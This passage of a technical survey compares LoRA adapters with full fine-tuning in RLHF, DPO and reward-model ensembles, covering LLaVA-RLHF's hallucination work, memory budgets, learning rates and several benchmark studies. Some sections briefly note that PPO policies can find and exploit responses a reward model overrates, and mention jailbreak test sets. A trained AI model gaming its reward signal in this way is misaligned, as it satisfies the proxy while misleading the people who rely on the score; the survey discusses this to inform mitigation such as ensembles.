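Here s is the standard deviation between seeds and n is the number of runs for each method. If s is 2 points, about what they measured for LoRA at the conventional rate, one run of each method can reliably detect only a gap of about 8 points, while fifteen runs of each can detect a gap of 2. If Google's policies varied by a similar amount, chance could easily produce the 1.6-point gap on VQAv2 or hide a real gap of that size. Chance would not normally produce gaps of 17 points, so poor tuning or a failed run is a likelier cause of those.

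Failing to find a difference does not establish parity either, because a small or noisy experiment will often miss a real one. This applies to Hoffmann and colleagues' results, which showed no significant difference between familiar and unfamiliar topics. An equivalence test requires researchers to decide beforehand how small a difference would be unimportant, then show that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin.

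Alderete and colleagues set their equivalence margin at 2 points in either direction. With conventional learning rates, the interval ran from 1.17 to 2.95, so the test was inconclusive. With tuned rates, it ran from −0.75 to 0.00, so the methods counted as equivalent. With the conventional rates, the methods would have counted as equivalent under a 3-point margin and as not equivalent under a 1-point margin, so choosing the margin after seeing the results would have allowed either conclusion.

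For RLHF, a comparable test could have a judge choose between the LoRA policy's and the fully fine-tuned policy's answers to the same prompt. If the two policies were equally good, about 1,700 prompts would be needed to keep the 90% interval around a 50% win rate within 2 points of 50%. That number accounts only for the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. The comparison would also need several training runs of each policy and a judge accurate enough to detect a meaningful difference.

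### What the model has to produce

Whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning can also depend on what the model is trained to output. Besides the encoder, Alderete and colleagues trained a decoder, which generates text. When they trained the decoder to write only "safe" or "unsafe", LoRA reached 78.7% and full fine-tuning 81.3%. When they trained it to add a sentence explaining its verdict, both reached about 82.6%.

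Because the explanation came after the verdict, it could improve the verdict only through training. Extra tokens alone did not account for the benefit, since an identical sentence after every verdict brought no improvement, while explanations borrowed from other prompts with the same label gave LoRA 60% of the gain. The researchers had not tuned the decoder's learning rates as they had the encoder's, and LoRA without explanations improved by 1.7 points at half the original rate, so some of the gain may reflect poor tuning. Still, a gap measured on one kind of output may not apply to another.

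A small gap on familiar data may not stay small elsewhere. At the conventional learning rates, the encoder's two-point gap grew to almost six on WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic prompts that includes disguised attacks. LoRA scored 63.8% on it and full fine-tuning 69.6%. The LoRA encoder also wrongly flagged 37.9% of harmless prompts written to look dangerous, compared with 27.1% for the fully fine-tuned one. Google's March experiments tested models on held-out data from the same sources as their training data, and Sidahmed and colleagues left broader generalization to future work.

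## LLaVA-RLHF: adapters in a vision-language model

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) used LoRA to train LLaVA-RLHF, a model that answers questions about pictures. They describe it as the first multimodal model trained with RLHF. (They are a different group from Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, who ran the AlpacaFarm experiments.)

LLaVA-RLHF was designed to reduce visual hallucination, meaning claims that the image does not support. One test question was about the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but the picture showed only a parked motorcycle. The original LLaVA model answered that the rider was a woman, and an improved supervised version answered that it was a man. After RLHF, the model replied that the image showed only a parked motorcycle and did not reveal the rider's gender.

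### Which parts the team trained

LLaVA-RLHF has three parts. The image encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, cuts the picture into 14-by-14-pixel squares and turns each square into a vector. A 336-by-336-pixel picture gives 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. The projection layer, a single matrix, converts them to the size of the language model's word vectors. The language model, Vicuna, takes them as input along with the question and generates the answer. Vicuna has 7 or 13 billion weights, and the encoder has about 0.3 billion.

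| Stage | Image encoder | Projection layer | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alignment | Frozen | Trained | Frozen |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Unclear | Trained | Trained in full |
| Reward model | Frozen | Frozen | Adapters, plus a new scoring layer |
| PPO | Frozen | Frozen | Adapters |

The entry is unclear because the sources conflict on whether the encoder was trained in the supervised stage. In the paper's general outline, the encoder and the language model are trained together, but the original LLaVA recipe kept the encoder frozen. For the later stages, LLaVA-RLHF's project page states that only the LoRA module changed.

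The paper's Appendix F gives the adapters a rank of 64 and puts them on both the attention and the feed-forward modules. The image encoder has modules of both kinds too, so this description alone does not settle where the adapters went. The size of the released adapter does. Each of Vicuna 13B's 40 layers has four matrices of 5,120 by 5,120 and three of 5,120 by 13,824, so adapters on the language model alone hold

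40 × 64 × (4 × 10,240 + 3 × 18,944) ≈ 250 million weights.

At 2 bytes each, the adapter parameters take up 501 MB, exactly the size of the policy's adapter file in *LLaVA-RLHF-13b-v1.5-336*, which the team released on Hugging Face under the account zhiqings. Adapters on the encoder would have added about 57 MB.

Because the encoder is frozen, the policy and the reference model receive identical image vectors, and a system can compute them once for both, much as trlX does with its frozen lower layers. The training gradient also stops at the first adapted layer, so it doesn't pass back through the encoder.

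### Fitting a larger reward model

The team wanted a reward model that was better at interpreting images than the policy it would score, so they trained both the 7B and the 13B policy against a 13B reward model. PPO's critic, which starts as a copy of the reward model, also has 13 billion weights. A run with the 7B policy therefore involves two models with 7 billion weights and two with 13 billion.

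The byte counts used for Hydra give these totals before activations:

| Arrangement | Memory |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning of policy and critic | 356 GB |
| LoRA, four separate models | 86 GB |
| LoRA, one shared 7B base and one shared 13B base | 47 GB |

Sun, Shen and colleagues say that they used LoRA throughout RLHF to fit all four models on one GPU. They trained on eight 80 GB A100s, so presumably each GPU held its own set of models and processed part of each batch. Four separate 16-bit models would leave no room for activations, which suggests that the models shared base weights or that the team stored them at lower precision. The released files are one supervised model and separate adapters for the policy and the reward model, which is consistent with sharing.

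Eight such GPUs have 640 GB of memory in total, so full fine-tuning might have been possible by splitting the models across them, though this would have required moving weights between GPUs at every step. LoRA made the larger reward model much easier to use.

### Collecting preferences about hallucination

The preference data came from 10,000 LLaVA conversations held out from supervised training. The supervised model generated alternative final answers, and crowdworkers compared them in pairs. They picked the answer with fewer hallucinations, and considered helpfulness only if the two were tied. The set cost about $3,000, or 30 cents per comparison.

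One of the worked examples for the crowdworkers contradicts itself. Its verdict is that the first description of a sleeping cat has fewer hallucinations, but according to the explanation below it, the first description gets the position of the paws wrong and the second is accurate. If the workers saw the example in that form, it may have added noise to the labels.

A reward model built from the supervised model also inherits its weaknesses. If the supervised model tends to describe a handbag that isn't in the image, the reward model may make the same mistake and give a high score to an answer that mentions it. In early experiments, the reward model sometimes missed the policy's hallucinations for this reason.

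Fact-RLHF, the team's remedy, gives the reward model text that the policy doesn't receive. For photographs from the COCO dataset, this text is five human-written captions. For questions from A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, it is three written explanations of the answer. The reward model receives the text both during training on the comparisons and when scoring the policy's responses, so if a response mentions a handbag, the reward model can check the captions for one. But captions usually mention only the main contents of a picture, so they can't confirm every true detail.

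Fixed rules supplement the reward model's score. A correct answer to a multiple-choice or yes/no question adds 2 points, and an incomplete response subtracts 8. The rules also add a length term, equal to the number of tokens divided by 896, times a coefficient of −10 for general questions, −40 for detailed descriptions and +2.5 for complex reasoning. A 300-token response therefore loses 3.3 points on a general question and 13.4 as a detailed description, but gains 0.8 on a reasoning question. The team added the length penalties because RLHF tends to make answers longer, and longer answers about images tend to contain more hallucinations.

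PPO then ran for about 500 steps of 512 responses each, with a KL coefficient of 0.1. The prompts were 50,000 LLaVA questions and 22,000 questions with known answers.

### What improved

The team tested open-ended answers on two benchmarks. On LLaVA-Bench, which has 90 questions, GPT-4 rates the model's answers and those of a text-only GPT-4, and the score is the model's rating as a percentage of the text-only GPT-4's rating. MMHal-Bench, which the team created, has 96 questions chosen because the original 13B LLaVA hallucinated on them. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6 using a human-written answer as a reference, and ratings below 3 count as hallucinations. A third benchmark, MMBench, is a multiple-choice test of general ability.

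| Model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA, 7B | 81.0 | 1.55 | 76% | 38.7 |
| Supervised, 7B | 86.3 | 1.76 | 67% | 52.1 |
| RLHF, 7B | 94.1 | 2.05 | 68% | 51.4 |
| Original LLaVA, 13B | 84.9 | 1.11 | 84% | 47.5 |
| Supervised, 13B | 85.2 | 2.43 | 55% | 57.5 |
| RLHF, 13B | 95.6 | 2.53 | 57% | 60.1 |

RLHF raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 7.8 points for the 7B model and 10.4 for the 13B model. The largest gains came on complex reasoning questions, where the 7B model went from 95.0 to 109.5. A score above 100 means GPT-4 rated the model's answers higher than those of text-only GPT-4.

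The results on hallucination are weaker than the paper's headline claim of a 60% improvement over other baselines on MMHal-Bench. At 13B, better supervised data account for 1.32 of the 1.42 points gained over the original LLaVA. RLHF raised the average score at both model sizes, but the number of answers with hallucinations also rose, by one or two out of 96. Informative answers get the highest ratings, so the average can rise when the answers without hallucinations become more informative.

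An example the team chose to show RLHF's benefits suggests how this happens. A sign in a photograph welcomes visitors to Houston, and the reference answer is that the picture shows an airport there. The supervised model gave the same answer. The RLHF model named George Bush Intercontinental Airport and placed the scene in baggage claim. Houston has two large airports, and the reference answer supports neither detail.

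Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, retested the released models on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images with labeled objects. The 7B model hallucinated in 46.6% of its descriptions, compared with 34.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. This gap doesn't measure the effect of RLHF, because LLaVA-RLHF started from a different supervised model, although the paper's table lists it as an addition to LLaVA-1.5. The comparison does show that LLaVA-1.5, a newer supervised model, hallucinated less without any RLHF.

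### What LoRA contributed

All these comparisons are between a model before RLHF and a model after it, so they measure what RLHF achieved with adapters. Nobody trained a fully fine-tuned policy for comparison, and one might have scored higher or lower than 94.1.

The ablations suggest that LoRA helped indirectly, by making it feasible to train a larger reward model, which accounted for most of the gain. With a 7B reward model, ordinary RLHF raised the 7B policy's LLaVA-Bench score only from 86.3 to 87.8. With a 13B reward model, the score reached 93.4. Adding captions and the fixed rules brought it to 94.1 and raised the MMHal-Bench score from 1.8 to 2.1. Ordinary RLHF had left the MMHal-Bench score unchanged, which the researchers attribute to longer answers. Because the captions and the length penalty were added together, the ablation can't show how much each one helped.

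The team also used the reward model without reinforcement learning, removing between 30% and 70% of LLaVA's training data based on the reward model's scores. Models trained on the remaining data scored at most 81.8 on LLaVA-Bench, barely above the original 81.0.

Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024) describe the other early project on preference training against visual hallucination in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*. They fully fine-tuned the language model inside their reward model, without LoRA, and froze the rest. Picking the best of 64 responses by the reward model's scores cut the hallucination rate of InstructBLIP, another vision-language model, by 55%. Because they used different data, a different measure and no PPO, their result can't replace the missing comparison.

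### Later preference training with adapters

Most later work on visual hallucination replaced PPO with DPO. Adapters remained common, often at much higher ranks. Yang and colleagues trained rank-256 adapters on LLaVA-1.5 using 4,800 examples in which GPT-4V, rather than a person, had corrected the model's own answers.

They found that DPO alone learned little from the corrected answers. The starting model gave those answers very low probabilities, and the KL constraint built into DPO discourages the large change in the policy needed to make them likely. They therefore fine-tuned an adapter on the corrected and ground-truth answers first, then continued training the same adapter with DPO. The table shows the results for the 7B model on AMBER, where coverage is the share of labeled objects that the descriptions mention.

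| Training | Descriptions with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 48.0% |
| Supervised LoRA only | 23.2% | 52.8% |
| Supervised LoRA, then DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% |

On heavily corrected answers, the average KL divergence from the original model was 0.039 per token after DPO alone and 0.371 after both stages. Most of the divergence came from the supervised stage. This is further evidence that using an adapter does not by itself keep a policy close to the original model, at least at such a high rank.

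With this two-stage recipe, switching off an adapter recovers the reference model only if the preference stage has its own adapter. The reference here is the model after supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues trained one adapter through both stages, so switching it off would give the original LLaVA-1.5, and DPO also needs a saved copy of the adapter from the end of supervised fine-tuning. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) describes a similar recipe at rank 128 that starts a second adapter for the preference stage, so switching off only that adapter gives the right reference.

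The table also shows that the final model hallucinated a third as often as the original but mentioned fewer of the objects that were there. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, found that a model also learned to say less in reinforcement learning with full fine-tuning and a frozen image encoder, so the problem can occur without adapters. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage, so one invented object counts against all the correct statements around it. The number of separate facts in a detailed description fell from 41.6 to 31.7.

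Long and colleagues scored each part of a sentence separately instead. A part lost a point if it included an invented object, gained a point if it named a new correct object, and lost a tenth of a point if it named no objects. They also labeled 5,000 training images for the presence or absence of 160 kinds of object, to address the gaps in captions. On other images labeled this way, coverage rose from 50.5% to 69.6%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 11.8% to 9.4%.

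### Whether to adapt the image encoder

Adapting only the language model, as LLaVA-RLHF does, is still common. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) reports DPO on LLaVA-1.5 and two generations of Qwen models, with adapters only on the language model. *ASTERISM* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on three vision-language models, all with the encoder and projection layer frozen.

Some experiments support this choice. In *Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-Thinking Reasoning* (2025), freezing the encoder improved the average scores of two InternVL models with 38 billion weights each. The researchers suspect that training on long chains of reasoning disturbs the match between image vectors and words. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) tested LoRA itself and found that adding adapters to the encoder made no statistically significant difference in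 any setting. Neither experiment used human preferences about hallucination, where an encoder that misses a small object might matter more than in a reasoning test.

*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025), however, found that reinforcement learning gave image encoders stronger and more precisely localized representations than supervised fine-tuning. Encoders trained on preferences also outperformed larger ones when built into vision-language models. Preference data can thus teach an encoder something useful, but a comparison with supervised fine-tuning doesn't measure how much a policy loses if its encoder stays frozen.

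Whether to freeze the vision encoder may depend on what the model is for. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), which describes a model that turns text and images into vectors, reports a large benefit from training the encoder but calls the evidence for vision-language models in general mixed. Software now supports several arrangements. *RL(HF) algorithms with LoRA Support*, a documentation page for the reinforcement learning library verl, lists using adapters on the language model while fully training the vision model as a common choice. At 16 bytes per weight, fully training an encoder as small as LLaVA-RLHF's would take about 5 GB before activations, so memory alone is not a strong reason to freeze it.

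The projection layer can also be trained without the encoder. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, 2025) describes a reward model that judges computer-generated images, in which only rank-128 adapters, the projection layer and a scoring head are trained.

### Few comparisons with full fine-tuning

Controlled comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning are rare in reinforcement learning for vision-language models. In one, Google's VQAv2 experiment on Gemini Pro, LoRA performed somewhat worse than full fine-tuning.

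*GuirlVG* (2025) also compares LoRA with full fine-tuning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL to find the button or field on a screen that matches an instruction. A program checked whether the chosen point fell inside the right box, so this was RLVR. After 500 steps, full fine-tuning scored 87.5 on the ScreenSpot benchmark and LoRA scored 87.4, with one result reported for each method. Full fine-tuning was unstable at the usual learning rate, so the researchers lowered it to 10⁻⁶.

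Each training step took 749.4 seconds with full fine-tuning and 28.4 seconds with LoRA, on six A6000 GPUs. LoRA does one-third less arithmetic, which can't explain a 26-fold difference. Each GPU has 48 GB of memory, so full fine-tuning may have spent most of its time moving data that did not fit. The gap would probably be much smaller on larger GPUs.

Some papers use both LoRA and full fine-tuning without comparing them. *DA-DPO* (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5 with rank-32 adapters in about 7 hours and fully fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision in 22, but the base models and learning rates differ. *RECAP* (2026) used rank-64 adapters on a Qwen2.5-VL model with 72 billion weights and compared several reinforcement learning methods, all with LoRA.

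Sun, Shen and colleagues built LLaVA-RLHF to address visual hallucination, but neither controlled comparison involved human judgments of it. Testing LoRA on this problem would require training the same supervised model on the same preferences with both methods, tuning the learning rate for each, and measuring coverage as well as hallucination.

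## LoRA in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on stored pairs of responses, so it needs no reward model, critic or sampling loop. This removes much of the memory problem that made LoRA attractive for PPO, but fully fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights still takes well over 100 GB. LoRA cuts this to about 15 GB, not counting activations.

It is less clear how much LoRA reduces quality compared with full fine-tuning. The broadest study of adapters in DPO included more than 300 experiments, but none used full fine-tuning, and the few direct comparisons are small.

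### How the loss works

The DPO loss given earlier rests on an exact solution to the RLHF objective. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, write that solution as

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The best policy is therefore the reference model with high-reward responses made more likely. Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response, but it cancels when the loss compares two responses to the same prompt. In compact form, the loss is

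loss = −log σ(u), with u = β · ( log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Multiplying each log-ratio by β gives an implicit reward, which is positive if training has made the response more likely. The implicit reward of y_w minus that of the other response is u, and σ(u) is the predicted chance that a person prefers y_w.

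Small changes in each token's probability can produce a large margin. Suppose β is 0.1 and both responses have 200 tokens. If training raises the probability of every preferred token by 5% and lowers that of every rejected token by 5%, the log-ratios differ by about 20. The margin is then 2, and σ(u) is 88%.

The gradient for a pair is proportional to σ(−u), where u is the margin, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly change it less. This factor starts at 50% and falls to 12% at a margin of 2. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same changes in probability would give a margin of only 0.2 and a factor of 45%. A low β therefore lets training move the policy much further from the reference model before the loss levels off.

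The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so it can fall even if both responses become less likely. According to *DPO Trainer*, a page in Hugging Face's TRL documentation, DPO usually works by making rejected responses less likely rather than by making preferred ones more likely.

### One base model, two sets of probabilities

As in Hydra, one base model with a switchable adapter can serve as both the policy and the reference model. It processes both stored responses once with the adapter on and once with it off. The pass with the adapter off stores no activations, because no gradient goes through it. Before the first update, the two passes give the same probabilities, so every margin is zero and the loss for every pair is log 2, or about 0.693.

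Unlike PPO, DPO trains on fixed responses, so the system can compute the reference log-probabilities once, before training, and store two numbers per pair. For a dataset of 42,507 pairs, that takes about 340 KB. This also works with full fine-tuning, so switching adapters is less of an advantage in DPO than in PPO.

The table applies the byte counts used for Hydra to Mistral-7B, which has 7.24 billion weights. Rank-16 adapters on all seven matrices in each layer add another 42 million.

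| Arrangement | Memory before activations |
|---|---|
| PPO, full fine-tuning, four models | 261 GB |
| DPO, full fine-tuning, reference model in memory | 130 GB |
| DPO, full fine-tuning, stored reference probabilities | 116 GB |
| DPO, LoRA, separate reference model | 30 GB |
| DPO, LoRA, adapter switched off for the reference | 15 GB |
| DPO, QLoRA, 4-bit base model | 4.3 GB |

Nearly all the remaining saving comes from avoiding gradients and optimizer state for the frozen weights. Activations add memory to every row, and DPO stores them for two responses per example. Even so, *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) reports running DPO with rank-32 adapters on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model using a single H200 GPU. Full fine-tuning of that model would need more than 500 GB of memory at 16 bytes per weight.

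### Starting from a QLoRA model

If supervised fine-tuning also used an adapter, switching off every adapter gives the wrong reference model, as with the two-stage LLaVA-1.5 recipe described earlier. One solution is to merge the supervised adapter into the base model and train a new one for DPO.

With QLoRA, the supervised adapter is trained on a base model rounded to 4 bits, so it fits less well when merged into the original 16-bit weights. An early version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* estimates that merging this way reduces performance by 1% to 2% and warns of more empty responses. Rounding the base model to 4 bits and converting it back to 16 bits before merging avoids that loss. But running DPO with QLoRA then requires rounding the merged model again, which introduces new errors.

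The alternative is to load the supervised adapter twice under different names. DPO trains one copy, and the other stays fixed and supplies the reference probabilities. Both copies use the same frozen base model, so the extra memory is only the size of one adapter.

### The main study of adapters in DPO

In *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, using both LoRA and QLoRA. They trained two pretrained models, LLaMA-1 7B and Mistral-7B, and an instruction-tuned version of each, Vicuna and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each experiment used five random seeds.

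The preferences came from two datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, each with a helpful part and a harmless part. Many of the preferred harmless answers in HH-RLHF decline to respond, while those in BeaverTails are more informative. Each run lasted 700 steps of 16 examples, so it used at most 11,200 pairs.

For DPO, the adapters had rank 16 and were applied to all seven matrices in each layer, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. For supervised fine-tuning, the adapters had rank 64 and were applied to only two attention matrices, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison of DPO with supervised fine-tuning therefore also compares different adapters.

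The table shows results on the BeaverTails dataset. Helpfulness is the win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval's 805 questions after training on the helpful part of the dataset. Harmlessness is a classifier's score for responses to 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, after training on the harmless part. Higher is better for both.

| Starting model | Helpful: supervised LoRA | Helpful: DPO LoRA | Helpful: DPO QLoRA | Harmless: supervised LoRA | Harmless: DPO LoRA | Harmless: DPO QLoRA |
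|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.9 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | −3.7 |
| Vicuna | 12.4 | 20.4 | 11.9 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12.3 | 19.0 | 15.3 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

With LoRA, DPO worked much better than supervised fine-tuning on the instruction-tuned models. On the pretrained models, it was worse for helpfulness and, with Mistral-7B, for harmlessness too. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model evaluates responses too poorly to supply DPO's implicit reward, and they recommend supervised fine-tuning first. The learning rate, ten times what Hugging Face recommends for DPO with LoRA, may also have contributed. The team searched for the best rank and α but describes no search over learning rates.

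DPO with QLoRA can make a model less harmless without lowering its score on knowledge tests. Training Mistral-7B on the helpful part of BeaverTails lowered its harmlessness score from 1.3 to −9.4 but slightly raised its MMLU accuracy, from 59.0% to 59.4%. Training on the harmless part of HH-RLHF instead raised the harmlessness score to 3.2, but MMLU accuracy fell to 48.4% and accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 39.5% to 14.9%. A model that declines to answer can look harmless while losing much of its usefulness, so studies of preference training need to test both harmlessness and capability.

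Mistral-7B-Instruct started with a harmlessness score of 1.3. DPO with QLoRA raised the score to 3.5 on harmless data and 2.2 on helpful data, but lowered it to about zero on a mixture of the two. The way BeaverTails was split may explain the drop. In the helpful part, the better answer is preferred whether or not it is safe, while in the harmless part, the safe answer is preferred. The same pair could therefore appear in the mixture with opposite labels.

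Training on the two parts separately and merging the resulting models worked better. The merged model scored 3.7 for harmlessness and had an AlpacaEval win rate of 15.7%, slightly above the better of the two separate models on each measure.

DPO took about 60 minutes on BeaverTails, compared with 15 for supervised fine-tuning, on one A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory. DPO processes two responses per example and needs reference probabilities for both, so it requires roughly three times as much arithmetic. The DPO run also had adapters on five additional matrices, which probably account for some of the remaining difference in time.

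### LoRA and QLoRA compared

Thakkar and colleagues conclude that LoRA and QLoRA perform similarly, which their results support for knowledge but not for open-ended answers. Across the eight combinations of model and BeaverTails data, DPO's AlpacaEval win rate averaged 10.3% with LoRA and 7.8% with QLoRA, and LoRA was ahead in seven. The largest gap, 8.5 points on Vicuna, is about 69 of the 805 questions, far more than the choice of questions would normally produce.

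On MMLU, QLoRA equaled or slightly beat LoRA in all eight cases, by 0.7 points on average. Rounding the base model to 4 bits therefore does not seem to have destroyed much knowledge. The QLoRA policies may have changed less during training, which would explain both results. Measuring their KL divergence could test this.

The evidence from supervised learning is also inconclusive for larger models. *Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the original QLoRA experiments did not establish that QLoRA matched full 16-bit fine-tuning in models with 33 and 65 billion weights.

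### Comparisons with full fine-tuning

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with rank-16 LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to school mathematics problems, not from human judgments. Besides DPO, the experiment included SimPO, a variant that uses the average log-probability per token and no reference model.

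Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, used a much smaller model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The task was to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. The LoRA adapters had rank 8.

| Experiment | Training | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, mathematics | Supervised | 18.35 | 18.04 |
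| Li, mathematics | DPO | 14.44 | 16.00 |
| Li, mathematics | SimPO | 6.90 | 6.90 |
| Feng and Yang, matching questions | Supervised | 89.87 | 87.70 |
| Feng and Yang, matching questions | DPO | 90.05 | 88.48 |

Li concludes that LoRA had no detectable effect at this size, but the experiment could have missed a large effect. Two DPO runs with full fine-tuning had a standard deviation of 2.01 points, and there was only one LoRA run. By the earlier formula for detectable differences, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 7 points. That is larger than the 3.8 points by which DPO with full fine-tuning improved the starting model.

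The measure is also a poor guide to ability because much of the score depends on formatting. The untrained model scored 10.69% when its answers had to follow a strict format and 62.9% when they did not. The paper gives a single learning rate, 10⁻⁶, which would normally be low for LoRA.

In the GPT-2 experiment, LoRA was already 2.2 points behind full fine-tuning after the supervised stage, and it was 1.6 points behind after DPO. Feng and Yang chose the DPO learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, using full fine-tuning only. They also left the reference model out of the loss. With only two possible labels, such a loss is the ordinary classification loss with the model's scores multiplied by β, so the experiment is closer to supervised learning than to preference training.

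Ferrara and colleagues varied the learning rate on a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Rank-32 LoRA at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ matched full fine-tuning at 5 × 10⁻⁷, while LoRA at 2 × 10⁻⁵ overshot. This is the clearest evidence that LoRA can match full fine-tuning under DPO, though only for a small model.

Their main experiment also suggests that adapters don't protect a policy from biased labels. They added signatures to the responses and simulated annotators who tended to prefer women's names. Full fine-tuning of the 0.5-billion-parameter model raised the share of women's names from about half to 96%, and LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model raised it from 46.5% to 96.7%.

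Comparing LoRA ranks doesn't show how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports roughly the same DPO results at ranks 16 and 64 on four models. The researchers wanted to include full fine-tuning but ran out of memory, so they relied on work by Thinking Machines, which tested supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not DPO. In the jailbreak experiments by Mou and colleagues described earlier, models trained with DPO learned more of the intended behavior under full fine-tuning than under LoRA, but their other abilities suffered more damage.

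### Learning rates in published recipes

Hugging Face recommends a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for full fine-tuning with DPO and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for LoRA, following the common rule that LoRA needs a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. The full fine-tuning rate matches the one used for Zephyr, an early open chat model trained with DPO. *FocalPO* (2025) lists Zephyr's settings as a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a β of 0.01 and a batch size of 128.

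Researchers using LoRA for DPO have chosen very different learning rates, even at the same stated rank of 16. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) used 5 × 10⁻⁷, with the same β as Zephyr. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) used 5 × 10⁻⁵ on Mistral-7B, though its reported count of about 160 million trained weights fits rank 64 better. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used 10⁻⁴, which is 200 times the lowest rate.

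The rate of 10⁻⁴ came from a search on 500 validation examples, but the lowest rate tried was 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the search could not have picked Hugging Face's value. The best rate also depends on β, α, the batch size and the number of steps, so the earlier caution about comparing methods at conventional rates applies to DPO too.

### Why the results may not carry over to PPO

A match between LoRA and full fine-tuning under DPO shows that an adapter can fit a fixed set of preferences, but it doesn't show that LoRA will also match full fine-tuning under PPO. In a DPO comparison, both policies learn from the same responses, whereas in PPO each policy generates its own, so a small early difference between them changes which responses they sample and what they learn next. PPO also has a critic, which may need more adapter capacity than the policy does.

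The stored responses may also be ones that the policy would never write. UltraFeedback, which *FocalPO* uses with Zephyr's settings, contains responses from several language models. When DPO makes a rejected response less likely, the lost probability must go to other responses, which may not be in the data. If those responses are bad, nothing in the loss corrects them. PPO would sample some of them, and the reward model could give them low scores. But PPO can also find responses that the reward model overrates, so a LoRA policy that behaves well under DPO may still learn to exploit a reward model under PPO.

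*Hierarchical Alignment* (2025) compares DPO training with adapters in different blocks of layers, on models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Placing the adapters in the middle layers reduced the loss most clearly. A lower loss does not guarantee better writing, however, and the researchers caution that the quality of the generated text needs its own test.

Li also compared DPO with a version of GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using full fine-tuning for both. The model solved 58.0% of the school mathematics problems after GRPO and 49.1% after DPO, although DPO's preference pairs came from the model's own answers. On harder competition problems, the five methods tested scored within about half a point of one another. Even without adapters, the effect of sampling new responses during training can depend heavily on the task.

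## Reward-model ensembles and personal reward models built from adapters

DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, but for methods that do, adapters make it practical to keep several. A developer can train a group of reward models, called an ensemble, on the same preferences and compare their scores, or train a separate model for each person. Google's comparison found that a single LoRA reward model is about as accurate as a fully fine-tuned one. The benefit of using several depends on how much they differ.

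### Why one reward model is a weak point

A preference dataset contains little information about answers unlike those in it, so reward models trained on it can agree on familiar answers and disagree on new ones. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of the T5 language model that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preferences. At the largest size, 3 billion weights, the 25 reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new summaries, their choices differed more than half the time. The disagreement grew as RLHF moved the policy further from its starting point.

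A policy trained against one reward model can exploit errors specific to that model. Averaging the scores of several models dilutes such errors, and a wide spread in the scores suggests that the average may be wrong.

Two reward models that rank every answer identically can still seem to disagree when the spread of their scores is measured, because the reward-model loss ignores any constant that a model adds to all its scores for a prompt. To correct for this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))², which pulls the average of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

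There are several ways to combine the scores. Suppose three models score two answers:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 1.8, −0.5 | 1.1 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| B | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

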